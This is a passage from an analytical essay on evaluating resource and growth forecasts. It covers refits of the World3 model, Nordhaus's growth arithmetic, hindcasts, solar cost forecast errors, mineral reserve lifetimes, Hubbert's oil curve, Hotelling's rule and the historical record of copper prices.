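| Carbon dioxide, for pollution | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Fossil fuel use, for resources | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Education index, for services | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
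| Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.343 |
| Total | | 0.3318 | 0.2719 |

Refitting the model reduced its total error by 18%. (Recalculating with the stated weights gives totals of 0.338 before and 0.281 after, a fall of about 17%.) Almost all of the improvement came from industrial production, pollution, services and the ecological footprint. The fit got worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. The worse fit for resources matters more than its weight in the total suggests, because resource depletion causes the collapse in the refitted model.

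An error above 1 for food is very poor. The units of the model and the data don't match for five of the series, including food, so Nebel and colleagues compared annual rates of change instead of levels. On this measure, a forecast of no change in any year would have an error of at least 1 for a growing series, and not much more if growth is steady. World3's food forecast was therefore roughly as accurate as a forecast of no change. For population, which has the largest weight, they compared levels, where small errors are much easier to achieve.

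Some of the fitted parameters are also hard to believe. Fitting raised the share of working-age people (15 to 64) in the labour force from 0.75 to 1.02, which makes the labour force larger than the working-age population. It also lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116, and cut the time needed to develop land for cities and industry from ten years to about six months. These values are most likely compensating for mistakes elsewhere in the equations, which would improve the fit without making the model a better description of the world.

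The refitted stock of resources is 30% larger than the original, but this result depends on the starting value of the search. When Nebel and colleagues started from a doubled stock, the search settled between the original and the doubled figure, with a slightly lower total error than a search from the original stock could achieve. Fifty years of data therefore do not determine the size of the stock, although the timing of the collapse depends on it. Nebel and colleagues report that every version they tried still overshot and collapsed. This is true of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't help determine the size of the stock or the timing of the collapse.

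The three works disagree even about which scenario is closest to the data. Turner found the reference run closest, while Branderhorst favored the technology and doubled-resources runs. Nebel and colleagues used the same 2004 version of World3 as Branderhorst but found that the reference run fit slightly better than the doubled-resources run, with errors of 0.3318 and 0.3474. The ranking evidently depends on the choice of data series, weights and error measure. All three works rank World3 scenarios against one another, but comparing the scenarios with each series' own past trend would better test whether the model adds anything.

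### What a good fit can show

Meadows and colleagues cared less about dates than about whether the world system levels off, oscillates or collapses. They called these patterns "behavior modes". In their view, the feedback loops determine the pattern, so different numbers might shift a collapse by some decades but would not remove it. Tests of the model give this some support. Branderhorst reports that several critics found that small changes in the parameters could alter the curves considerably, but that a later study by Turner repeated those changes and still got overshoot and collapse.

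This is a fair reply to a critic who treats 2015 as a firm prediction, but it also removes most of the support that the book could get from matching the data. Before the peak, nearly all the scenarios rise together, including those that never collapse. In Branderhorst's comparison, the pollution and resource curves, which trigger a collapse, had barely begun to differ between the four scenarios. The stabilized run matched the resource data as well as the reference run did. A forecaster who expected steady growth to continue indefinitely would also have matched much of the data up to 2020.

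Meadows and colleagues limit World3's validity to the period before growth ends, because people would surely change their behaviour in a collapse. Nebel and colleagues say much the same about their own version. This is reasonable, but it means that a good fit before the peak tests only the feedback loops that drive growth, which hardly anyone doubts. The turn from growth to decline distinguishes World3 from a model of continued growth, but both groups ask readers to ignore the date the model gives for it.

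They did not always keep to this position. The 1972 book states that, without major change in the system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a conditional forecast, and nobody can check it until about 2070. The 1992 book, in a passage that Nordhaus quotes, warns that without significant reductions in the use of materials and energy, "there will be in the coming decades an uncontrolled decline" in food per head, energy use and industrial production. The world now uses far more energy and materials than it did in 1992, so the condition for this forecast was met. More than three decades later, all three measures have so far risen.

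Nor can defenders easily claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Nebel and colleagues complain that the world largely ignored it.

A better defence is that The Limits to Growth underestimated one number, the stock of resources. Jørgen Randers, who worked on all three books, accepted in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the reference run assumed, and suggested that pollution, mainly from greenhouse gases, would end growth instead. The doubled-resources run would then be the right one to compare with the data. This is a sensible response to evidence, and climate change makes it somewhat plausible, but a close match is much less impressive when the run was chosen from a dozen after seeing the data. The data are also least clear for pollution. Branderhorst found the model's pollution about 20% too low against a series for plastics and 59% too high against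 carbon dioxide.

### Industrial output since 2024

The model refitted by Nebel and colleagues puts the collapse sooner, between 2024 and 2030, with industrial output peaking at about the time they were writing. They saw possible early signs in slowing industrial growth, the fall in the UN's Human Development Index after 2019 and the rise in the death rate in 2020. The pandemic is a simpler explanation for the last two, and the index has since passed its 2019 level. Nebel and colleagues also say that the timing of the peak is unreliable, because resources and pollution, the two possible causes of a collapse, are the hardest sectors to compare with data.

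Industrial output has kept growing. UNIDO reports that manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024. That is about 2% per head. In the second quarter of 2025, manufacturing output rose by 1.1%, according to Daily News' *Global manufacturing in Q2 2025* (2025). Industrial production rose by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, with growth in every region, according to *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund brief covering 118 economies.

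Global factory output grew more in the second quarter of 2026 than in any quarter since the spring of 2021, according to S&P Global (2026), which surveys purchasing managers at manufacturers worldwide. Growth in July was only slightly slower.

The growth is uneven. Chinese industrial output rose by 5.3% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to official data (Tao and Chu, 2026, *China's value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters*). In the euro area, output in September was 1.5% lower than a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Eurozone Industrial Output Rises 0.2% but Remains Below 2025 Level*). The model does not produce a weak region within a growing total, though a world average could hide early trouble in a few places.

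The window runs until 2030, so the refitted model could still be right about the collapse, though it was wrong about the peak in industrial output. Anyone checking the forecast before then could also track the share of the world's capital that goes into extraction. In World3 that share rises from 5% to 60% as resources run down, and it has to start rising before industry can collapse for lack of resources. None of the three comparisons measures it. Nebel and colleagues come closest by noting that oil now returns less energy per unit of energy spent extracting it, but that is evidence about one fuel, and the collapse in World3 depends on resources as a whole taking more capital to extract.

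## Testing whether a forecast depends on leaving out technical change

In World3, technology improves only in single steps, such as a one-off doubling of farm yields. In the review quoted above, Nordhaus argued that a model without continuing technical change will produce decline almost whatever else it contains. To show this, he built a growth model simple enough to solve by hand, in which living standards fall if productivity does not grow and rise if it grows by more than a quarter of a percent a year.

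### Nordhaus's growth equation

The model adds natural resources and land to the production function described earlier:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.2 × R^0.1 × T^0.1

R is the flow of natural resources into production, T is land, and A is again total factor productivity. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. It also equals the input's share of income, so Nordhaus used income shares to choose the values.

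Labour grows with population, at a rate n. Land is fixed. The economy uses up the same fraction d of its remaining resources every year, so the flow R shrinks at the rate d. Capital grows as fast as output, an assumption that World3 shares. If h is the growth rate of A and y the growth rate of output, the growth rates add up like this:

y = h + 0.6n + 0.2y − 0.1d

Solving for y and subtracting n gives the growth of output per head, g:

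g = (h − 0.2n − 0.1d) / 0.8

The term 0.2n is the drag from diminishing returns. Land and resources together have a weight of 0.2 and neither grows with the population, so population growth leaves each worker with less of both. The term 0.1d is the drag from depletion. Dividing by 0.8 accounts for capital, which grows faster when output does and so amplifies both growth and decline.

Without h, the rate of technical change, both remaining terms are negative, and living standards can only fall. Nordhaus used population growth of 1% a year and depletion of 0.5%, which reduce the growth of living standards by 0.2 and 0.05 percentage points. Technical change therefore has to exceed 0.25% a year for living standards to rise. He put its historical rate in developed countries at 1% to 2%, four to eight times that threshold.

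| Technical change per year | Growth of output per head | Living standards after 50 years (start = 1) | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.31% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.25% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 3.0 | 8.9 |

The initial stock of resources doesn't appear in the growth equation. Doubling it, with the same fraction used each year, makes output about 9% higher at every date but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Without technical change, output falls enough in 28 years to cancel that gain. This is why Nordhaus was unimpressed by the sensitivity runs in the two Limits books. Those runs doubled resources or farm output and still ended in collapse, because they changed the level of a limit without adding the missing growth in technology.

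The conclusion still holds under fairly large changes in the other numbers. With population growing at 2% a year, as it did around 1970, the threshold is 0.45%. With technical change of 1% and population growth of 1%, the flow of resources would have to shrink by 8% a year to stop living standards from rising.

The historical rate of 1% to 2% may overstate technical change, because total factor productivity growth is whatever output growth the measured inputs don't explain. If cheap energy contributed more to past growth than its share of income implies, part of that 1% to 2% came from resources, and the margin over the threshold is smaller.

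Nordhaus also estimated the drag directly, from separate studies of each resource. For 1980 to 2050 he expected scarcer energy to take about 0.16 percentage points a year off world growth, land 0.05, other minerals 0.03, and climate change and local pollution a combined 0.07. The total of 0.31 points would cut growth per head from 1.6% a year to 1.29%. He called the figures extremely tentative. Martin Weitzman, who commented on the paper when it appeared, thought that spending on pollution control could understate the true environmental drag by a factor of two or three. Tripling both environmental items raises the total to about 0.46 points, which would still leave growth per head at about 1.1% a year.

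### When technical change does not help

The exponents in Nordhaus's equation are fixed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of one. Resources then keep a tenth of income however scarce they become, because users can always replace them at a steady rate. If the elasticity is below one, Nordhaus calls the input "essential", meaning that each unit of output needs some minimum amount of it. As the input becomes scarcer, its share of income rises towards 100%, and output eventually falls as fast as the supply of that input.

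A small example shows how long this can take to become visible. Let X stand for labour, capital and land combined, including any technical change that makes them more productive, and suppose that X grows by 2% a year while the flow of resources R shrinks by 0.5%. With an elasticity of one half, and both inputs starting at 1, output is

Y = 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/R)

With an elasticity of one half, output after 50 years is 2.2 times its starting level, compared with 2.4 times with an elasticity of one. After a century, the figures are 3.5 and 5.8. With the lower elasticity, output peaks after about 143 years, at 3.9 times its starting level, and then declines permanently. Fifty years of output data would hardly distinguish the two economies, but the share of income going to resources would, since over that time it rises from 10% to 28% with the lower elasticity and stays at 10% with the higher one.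 Nordhaus found no comparable rise in the United States, where mining was less than 3% of real output in 1979.

Technical change can prevent this decline only if it raises what the economy gets from each unit of the scarce input. In the example, if a unit of resources did 1% more work every year, the effective supply would grow by 0.5% a year and output would never have to fall. Better machines for other tasks would only postpone the peak.

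Nordhaus lists three other conditions that lead to stagnation or decline without technical change. If land is essential for food, total output levels off and output per head falls at the rate of population growth. If population also rises whenever income does, people end up at subsistence. The third condition is a pollutant that accumulates, becomes catastrophic at a threshold P*, and is produced in a fixed amount v per unit of output. If nature removes a fraction a of it each year, the highest output the world can sustain is a × P*/v, and only a fall in v can raise that limit.

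Nordhaus used carbon dioxide as an example. If doubling its concentration were catastrophic and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the world could sustain emissions of about 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, a quarter more than in 1992. He stressed that nobody had shown these premises to be realistic. Emissions per unit of output have fallen since 1992, but output has more than doubled, and fossil fuels now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

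Prices don't remove any of these conditions. Nordhaus wrote that "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it," a point that economists who reject The Limits to Growth often leave out. He concluded that the dispute is an empirical one about how fast technology improves and how far one input can replace another, and that critics would go too far if they claimed decline was impossible.

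Leaving out technical change also does less harm where nothing encourages such change. The Limits to Growth projected that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil fuel use continued to grow. The actual figure was 370, as eoinaldo acknowledges in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a 2026 essay that is otherwise hostile to the book. Emitting carbon dioxide cost almost nothing in those thirty years, so hardly anyone had a reason to develop ways of avoiding it. Robert Stavins, the other commentator on Nordhaus's paper, made a related point about fish stocks and wild species. Nobody owns them, so prices don't properly reflect their growing scarcity, and some can collapse once their numbers fall below the minimum for breeding. Technical change can even make the scarcity worse, since better boats empty a fishery sooner.

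### Adding technology to the model

To test whether a forecast of decline depends on leaving out technical change, a modeller can add it and rerun the whole model. Robert Boyd did this for World2, Forrester's five-stock model, in a 1972 note in *Science* titled *World Dynamics*. He added technology as another stock, which raised food output and reduced resource use and pollution. With this change, the model settled at a high standard of living instead of collapsing.

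The test shows that Forrester's conclusion came from an assumption about technology that he had not justified separately, but not that Boyd's version was right. According to Hecox, the note was about the two opposite ideological positions in the debate, and the same equations could evidently express either. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, reviewed two modified versions of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated its value for policy.

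Leaving out technical change was common at the time. Lincoln Gordon, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, complained that the Limits team had ignored even known technical possibilities. Gordon (1976) found the same fault in Mesarovic and Pestel's model, although it was far more detailed and divided the world into ten regions.

Anyone running Boyd's test should state how fast the technology improves, because a slow rate may not change the forecast much. The depletion formula given earlier can illustrate this with World3's figures of 4% annual output growth and a resource stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

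| Technical change in resource use | Years until the stock is gone |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One step, cutting use per unit of output to a quarter | 93 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 1% a year | 71 |
| Falls by 2% a year | 90 |
| Falls by 3% a year | 125 |
| Falls by 4% a year | 250 |
| Falls by more than 4.4% a year | Never |

At the 1% to 2% a year that Nordhaus considered normal for overall productivity growth, the stock lasts only 11 to 30 years longer. To avoid depletion, the economy needs much faster savings, slower growth, or materials that were not in the original stock. The calculation ignores the rising cost of poorer ores, which favors the optimists' case. Technical change easily reverses the result in Nordhaus's model because he also assumes easy substitution.

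Forrester and two colleagues replied in the journal *Policy Sciences* to an earlier attack by Nordhaus, from 1973. Their reply is little known, but Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018) quotes its main passage with approval. Nordhaus had taken one equation from World2, which relates births to material living standards with food, crowding and pollution held constant, and plotted it against national birth rates and incomes. The equation's curve looked nothing like the data. Forrester and his colleagues objected that the other variables had not stayed constant in the real countries. When they ran the complete model, birth rates fell with rising income roughly as the data showed. They argued that a system has to be judged as a whole because its behaviour comes from the interactions between its parts.

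They were right about that comparison. A single curve from a model with many interacting parts is not a forecast, and a critic who tests it alone may reject a model that works. But the argument doesn't answer Boyd, who changed one part and then solved all the equations together, as Forrester required. It also doesn't show which equations to use. Hayes notes that World3 multiplies the effects of food, health care, pollution and crowding on life expectancy, where it could have added them, and that the two rules can give drastically different results. Because interactions matter so much in such a model, it is more important to have evidence for each of them.

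The Limits team objected to adding technology for a different reason. They called technological optimism "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to their findings, because they thought technology relieves the symptoms of growth in a finite world without removing the cause. They also assumed that societies recognise problems late, when it may no longer be possible to correct them. Hecox thought that the critics had never properly explained why they could ignore this delay. That criticism is fair, because assuming that technology responds instantly and at no cost is as arbitrary as leaving it out.

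Running such a term forward for long enough also leads to absurd results. Gordon started with world output per head of about $900 in 1974 and assumed it would keep growing at 3.1% a year. That gives $2,000 in 2000, $42,000 in 2100 and more than $9 million in 2276. The figure for 2000 was already far too high, because growth over the rest of the century was less than half as fast.

### Starting the model in the past

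The other test to ask for is a hindcast, in which the modeller starts the model at a past date and compares its results with what then happened. World3 was tuned to fit 1900–1970, so an informative hindcast has to start before 1900.

The best-known attempt is a critique by the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, published in the United States in 1973 as *Models of Doom*. Sam Cole and colleagues reported that if the model starts in 1850 instead of 1900, it shows a collapse by 1970. World population and industrial output were actually higher than ever in 1970. According to eoinaldo, the technology writer Kevin Kelly later said that runs starting in 1600 or 1800 also end in collapse about a century later.

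If a model predicts collapse about a century after almost any starting date, its prediction is not evidence that the present is special. The likely reason for the pattern is again that the model leaves out technical change. An estimate of the world's resources made in 1850 would have covered only the materials that people then knew how to find and use. It would have left out most of the oil, natural gas and aluminium that industry later depended on, and a model that treats resources as a stock that can only shrink cannot add them later.

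A hindcast that starts in 1850 has to use starting values for 1850, preferably as people at the time would have estimated them. Keeping the stocks of 1900 merely moves the whole run fifty years earlier, so it doesn't test the model.

Cole and his colleague Robert Curnow also ran the models backwards from 1900 and got unrealistic pasts. This is weaker evidence, because running a model backwards can magnify small errors, so even a good model could fail the test. For example, a model might track a stock of machines to which a constant number is added each year, while 5% of the stock wears out. If the starting figure is wrong by 1%, the error almost vanishes after fifty years of running forwards, but grows to 13% after fifty years of running backwards.

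The Meadows team's rebuttal appeared in the American edition of the Sussex book. According to Hayes, Forrester and the Limits team stood by their models and often said that the graphs showed only "dynamic tendencies", not predictions. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about individual figures, but not to the 1850 run, which got the pattern itself wrong because it showed a collapse when the world actually grew. Donella Meadows later conceded that World3 could not simulate the world's transition from the Industrial Revolution to whatever comes after it.

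That concession limits the model to a world in which the basic technologies stay much the same, though it may describe such a world well. A forecast to 2100 needs some reason to think that the next century will have no change comparable to the arrival of oil or electricity, and a good fit from 1900 to 1970 is not such a reason. The hindcast at least concerns only facts, whereas *The World Model Controversy* (2005) finds that the dispute, still unsettled after three decades, mixes disagreements about facts with disagreements about theories, principles and values.

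### Solar power: the error in measured data

Solar power is a good case for measuring the error because forecasters published thousands of cost projections and the outcomes are known. The projections covered only about ten years, a much shorter period than in the global models, but their errors were still very large.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models that combine energy, the economy and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all the projections were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

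Unlike World2, these models included technical change, but they limited it. Many had a floor on the cost of solar power or a cap on how quickly it could spread. Such limits prevent a model from projecting that solar will be adopted everywhere as soon as it becomes the cheapest option. But they are also assumptions about technology, and the modellers set them far too tightly.

Forecasts of solar deployment were also too pessimistic. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the end of 2024 it had nearly 1,900 gigawatts.

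A learning curve connects the two errors. It relates the cost of a technology to the total amount that manufacturers have ever produced:

C = C₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−b)

C is the cost, Z is cumulative production, and C₀ and Z₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar panels b has been about 0.32, so each doubling has cut the cost by about 20%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the extra production makes panels cheaper still. A modeller who underestimates deployment will therefore underestimate the fall in cost, and the high cost forecast will then seem to justify the low deployment forecast.

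The table shows what different methods would have predicted for 2020. The two learning-curve rows are approximate because they use installed capacity in place of cumulative production and apply the 20% rate for panels to whole systems.

| Method | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 1) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 5.1 |
| Average of the model projections | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| Learning curve, with the growth in capacity projected in 2009 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
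| A fall of 6% a year, faster than any model projection | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Learning curve, with the actual growth in capacity | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Outcome | 0.20 | |

The average model projection has a skill of only 0.16, measured in logarithms, against a forecast of no change. The learning curve does much better, but only when it uses the actual growth in capacity, which nobody knew in 2010. With the growth that the International Energy Agency expected, it is hardly better than the models. The learning curve's forecast is conditional on capacity growth, which was about as hard to foresee as the cost itself.

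Simple formulas predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did in one comparison. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both against the 2019 costs of six technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear power. The experts had given best guesses and ranges in earlier surveys, while the formulas extended past trends, either over time or along a learning curve. The formulas' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost than the experts' ranges, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case.

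It is less certain that production itself causes the fall in cost. When production grows exponentially, a learning curve and a steady annual decline give nearly the same forecast, so past data can't easily separate them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies and found the learning curve only slightly more accurate. The cause matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. A subsidy makes later panels cheaper if production drives costs down, but if costs would have fallen anyway, the government would do better to wait.

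Solar power is also an unusually favourable example. Nuclear power stations became more expensive to build in the United States and France as those countries gained experience with them. A forecaster in 1970 who applied a 20% learning rate to every new energy source would have been badly wrong about nuclear power, which many people then expected to become the cheapest. Forecasters should therefore estimate the rate from each technology's own cost record, and allow a wide range where that record is short.

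## Judging forecasts that a resource will run out or become dear

Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, but forecasters have usually expected minerals to become more expensive as miners extract more, because they take the best ore first and cannot make more of it. Forecasts that name a date when a mineral will run out have a very poor record. Forecasts that a mineral will become more expensive are harder to judge, because metal prices often double or halve within a few years for reasons that have little to do with how much is left.

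### How long reserves last

The usual calculation divides reserves by annual use. Meadows and colleagues call the result the static reserve index and correct it for growth in use with the depletion formula given earlier, which comes from adding up future use. If annual use starts at U and grows at the rate g, the total over T years is U × (e^(gT) − 1)/g, and the resource runs out when this total equals the stock S.

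In 1972 they did this for 19 minerals and fuels, using US Bureau of Mines figures from 1970. The table shows eight of them, with years in the last column counted from 1970.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years with five times the reserves | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1999 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 2011 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 | 2012 |
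| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 2018 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 2019 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 2020 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 2020 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 | 2025 |

All the dates have passed, and producers still extract all eight resources. They extract more of each than in 1970, except for mercury, which governments have restricted because it is poisonous.

Scoring the table as a list of forecasts would be unfair. Meadows and colleagues called the second column the "probable lifetime" of each resource only on the assumption that use kept growing at the same rate, and they added that real availability would depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitutes. They also modelled these influences for a mineral like chromium, with reserves that would last 400 years at constant use. In the model, costs eventually rise, users switch to other metals, and mining practically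 ends after 125 years. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years. So a model can include prices, better technology and substitution and still show a resource running out, if it treats today's reserves as all there is.

Their actual forecast was that most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially, regardless of new discoveries or technology. More than half of that century has passed, so we can provisionally judge the forecast against the price record below.

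### Why reserves grow

USGS, the US government's geological survey, describes reserves as the "working inventory" of mining companies. A company has to pay for drilling to prove that ore is there, and gains little from proving ore it won't mine for fifty years. Hardly anyone has a financial reason to study deposits that are still too poor to mine, either, according to a chapter on mineral supply from IIED, a research institute in London. Copper reserves have equalled about 38 years of use on average since 1960, according to *Long Term Availability of Copper* from ICSG, the intergovernmental body that follows the copper market. A reserve life of 38 years therefore mostly reflects how far ahead mining companies plan.

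The depletion formula also leaves out what people do when a mineral becomes scarce:

1. Demand outruns supply, stocks shrink and the price rises.
2. Poorer ore becomes worth mining. The lowest grade that pays is roughly the cost of mining and processing a tonne of rock, divided by the price of the metal times the share of it that the plant recovers. If a tonne of rock costs $30, copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and the plant recovers 85%, ore with 0.35% copper breaks even. At $15,000, ore with 0.24% does.
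3. Higher expected profits pay for exploration, which turns unknown or poorly known deposits into reserves.
4. They also pay for better methods. Cutting the cost of a tonne of rock from $30 to $20 lowers the break-even grade just as much as the price rise did, and the gain remains when the price falls again.
5. Buyers use less of the metal, recycle more or switch. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, optical fibre in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes.
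6. The extra supply and lower demand bring the price back down.

A new mine often takes more than ten years to open, so a shortage can keep prices high for a long time. Mines started in response may then open at the same time and cause a glut.

Copper shows how much difference these responses can make. The table combines reserve figures from USGS and Flanagan with mine output and the US producer price in 2025 dollars.

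| Copper | 1970 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves, million tonnes | 280 | 980 |
| Mined since 1970, million tonnes | – | about 735 |
| Mine output in the year, million tonnes | 5.9 | 23 |
| Reserves ÷ mine output, years | 47 | 43 |
| Estimated resources still in the ground, million tonnes | 1,600 | about 5,000 (2015) |
| Real price per tonne | $10,600 | $10,800 |

Since 1970, miners have extracted more than two and a half times that year's reserves. They have also added over 1,400 million tonnes to reserves, which are now three and a half times as large as in 1970. Demand grew more slowly than the 4.6% a year used in the 1972 calculation. At that rate, mine output would have reached 70 million tonnes by 2025, three times the actual figure.

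By 2002, miners had dug up as much copper as the entire 1970 reserve. Copper's real price that year was about $3,000 a tonne, 72% lower than in 1970 and marginally below the previous low of 1932. Reserves grew for three decades while the price fell, so most of the growth must have come from cheaper methods and exploration, not from high prices turning waste rock into ore, as the simplest account of the feedback suggests. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* credits advances in the 1980s that made low-grade oxide ores profitable. Earlier in the century, large open pits and froth flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed rock with bubbles, had made other poor ores profitable. High prices may have encouraged some of these inventions, but a forecaster cannot count on inventions arriving in time.

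Critics who expect copper to run short now worry more about the effort of mining poorer ore than about how much of it there is. Arndt and Philibert (2025) think this worry may be overstated, because better methods have let miners work lower grades without large increases in energy use. The shortage of major discoveries is a better reason for caution. S&P Global (2025), which keeps a database of large copper deposits, finds few major new ones and reports that since 2007 companies have increasingly preferred to expand deposits at or near existing mines. This makes sense for a company that wants cheap inventory, but old mining districts cannot supply growing demand indefinitely.

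Definitions of reserves vary too. The world total includes 100 million tonnes for Australia, but Flanagan notes that only 27 million of those meet the country's industry code for reserves. Using the stricter figure would cut the world total by 7%.

A careful forecaster might replace reserves with the 5,000 million tonnes of copper that geologists think is in the ground, including undiscovered deposits. That amount would last a little over 70 years if mining kept growing at its average rate since 1970, about 2.5% a year. But the equivalent estimate in 1970 was only 1,600 million tonnes, so even the broadest measure of the stock has tripled despite decades of mining. The calculation is still useful for showing that mine output cannot grow tenfold every century for very long, and that at some point recycled copper would have to supply most of the increase.

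### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, did not assume that output would grow until the last barrel. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he argued that a region's output starts at zero, rises to a peak and eventually returns to zero, and that the area under the curve is the total amount the region will ever produce. The usual equation for such a curve, which Hubbert adopted in later work, is

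P = k × Q × (1 − Q/Q∞)

P is output in a year, Q is everything produced so far, Q∞ is the eventual total, and k is the growth rate at the start. Output grows almost exponentially at first, peaks when half of Q∞ has been produced, and then falls as fast as it rose. By 1956 the United States had produced about 52 billion barrels of oil, and its annual output was about 2.5 billion. Given these figures, output would peak in about 1964 if the eventual total were 150 billion barrels, and in 1972 if it were 200 billion. Hubbert, who drew the first curves by hand, got about 1965 and 1970 from the same totals.

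| Hubbert's 1956 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US oil peaks in about 1970 at 3 billion barrels a year (with the higher total) | Peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion, passed that record in 2018, reached 4.8 billion in 2024 |
| US natural gas peaks in about 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year | Already 22 trillion in 1970, about 38 trillion in 2024 |
| World oil peaks in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year | About 25 billion in 2000, about 30 billion in 2024 |

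The US oil forecast was impressive, although Hubbert's other estimate of total recoverable oil would have put the peak five years too early. Most of the industry expected output to keep growing, but production outside Alaska fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1980. The real price of oil rose several-fold over the same period, so higher prices evidently could not restore output from the kind of wells companies then knew how to drill.

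The rest of the curve was less accurate. By 2008 US output, again excluding Alaska, was about 50% above the symmetrical curve for 200 billion barrels. Companies then combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale, which Hubbert's total had left out. The curve gives little more than 1 million barrels a day for 2024, when actual output was about 13 million. The United States has now produced well over the 200 billion barrels that the curve assumed as its eventual total.

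Hubbert's totals for gas and for world oil were too small from the start. A curve of this kind can give a date only if Q∞, the total amount that will ever be produced, is estimated separately. Analysts have tried to estimate Q∞ from production data by plotting P/Q, annual production divided by cumulative production, against Q, cumulative production. This gives a straight line that reaches zero at Q∞. The line stays straight only until producers start using a new source, so before the shale boom it would have given a seemingly reliable but wrong total.

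A depletion forecast succeeds if output falls because the resource has become harder to get. The best sign is a lasting fall in output together with a high real price. Falling output alone proves little, as mercury shows. High prices alone also prove little, since the real price of copper almost quadrupled between 2002 and 2007 while mine output rose by 13%. The forecaster should also state in advance which sources count. Hubbert's forecast for US oil succeeds as a forecast of output from conventional wells in the lower 48 states but fails as a forecast of how much oil the country could produce. The forecaster should also say in advance how long the decline must last. Twenty years would be a reasonable minimum, because a shortage of mines or wells can take more than a decade to correct.

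### Hotelling's rule

The economist Harold Hotelling gave the standard theory of how the price of an exhaustible resource should move in 1931. Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne today or leave it in the ground. Selling it earns the price less the cost of extraction, and the owner can invest that money at interest. Leaving it in the ground pays only if the net price rises at least as fast. If owners expect it to rise more slowly, they sell now, which lowers today's price. If they expect it to rise faster, they wait, and today's price goes up. In balance, the net price therefore grows at the interest rate:

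p(t) − c(t) = (p(0) − c(0)) × (1 + r)^t

Here p is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more tonne, and r is the interest rate. At first, the market price rises more slowly than the net price because extraction costs make up much of the market price.

As a rough test, suppose extraction costs made up four fifths of copper's price in 1970 and the real interest rate was 3%. Under the rule, the net price (the price minus extraction costs) would have grown fivefold by 2025, from about $2,100 to $10,800 a tonne. If extraction costs had stayed the same, copper would have cost about $19,300. Its real price was $10,800, so the rule could have held only if extraction had become practically free.

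Formal tests are difficult because companies rarely publish what their last tonne cost to produce. In 1982 Margaret Slade fitted curves to a century of real prices for metals and fuels and found that most fell and then began to rise, the pattern expected if technology offset depletion for a while and then fell behind. Many of those prices then fell for most of the next twenty years. Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith (1991) used the costs of Canadian metal mines to estimate the value of ore in the ground, and firmly rejected the theory.

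Merton Miller and Charles Upton got a better result in 1985 by testing a different implication. If the net price rises at the interest rate, a barrel in the ground is worth today's net price no matter when its owner plans to extract it. The stock-market values of US oil and gas companies roughly fitted this prediction, although a later sample gave weaker support.

Hotelling's reasoning about a mine owner's choice can be sound even though his rule forecasts badly. The rule assumes a known stock, but real owners keep learning of new deposits and cheaper methods, and each surprise lowers the starting point from which the net price is supposed to grow. Because the surprises have gone mostly in that direction for a century, forecasters should have learned to expect them. The rule alone is therefore a poor basis for projecting a price decades ahead.

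### The record of metal prices

Copper prices have swung widely over the long run, with hardly any trend. Prices are again in 2025 dollars, and all but the last are US producer prices.

| Year | Real price of copper per tonne |
|---|---|
| 1900 | $13,800 |
| 1932 | $3,000 |
| 1950 | $6,300 |
| 1970 | $10,600 |
| 1980 | $8,700 |
| 1990 | $6,700 |
| 2002 | $3,000 |
| 2007 | $11,200 |
| 2025 | $10,800 |
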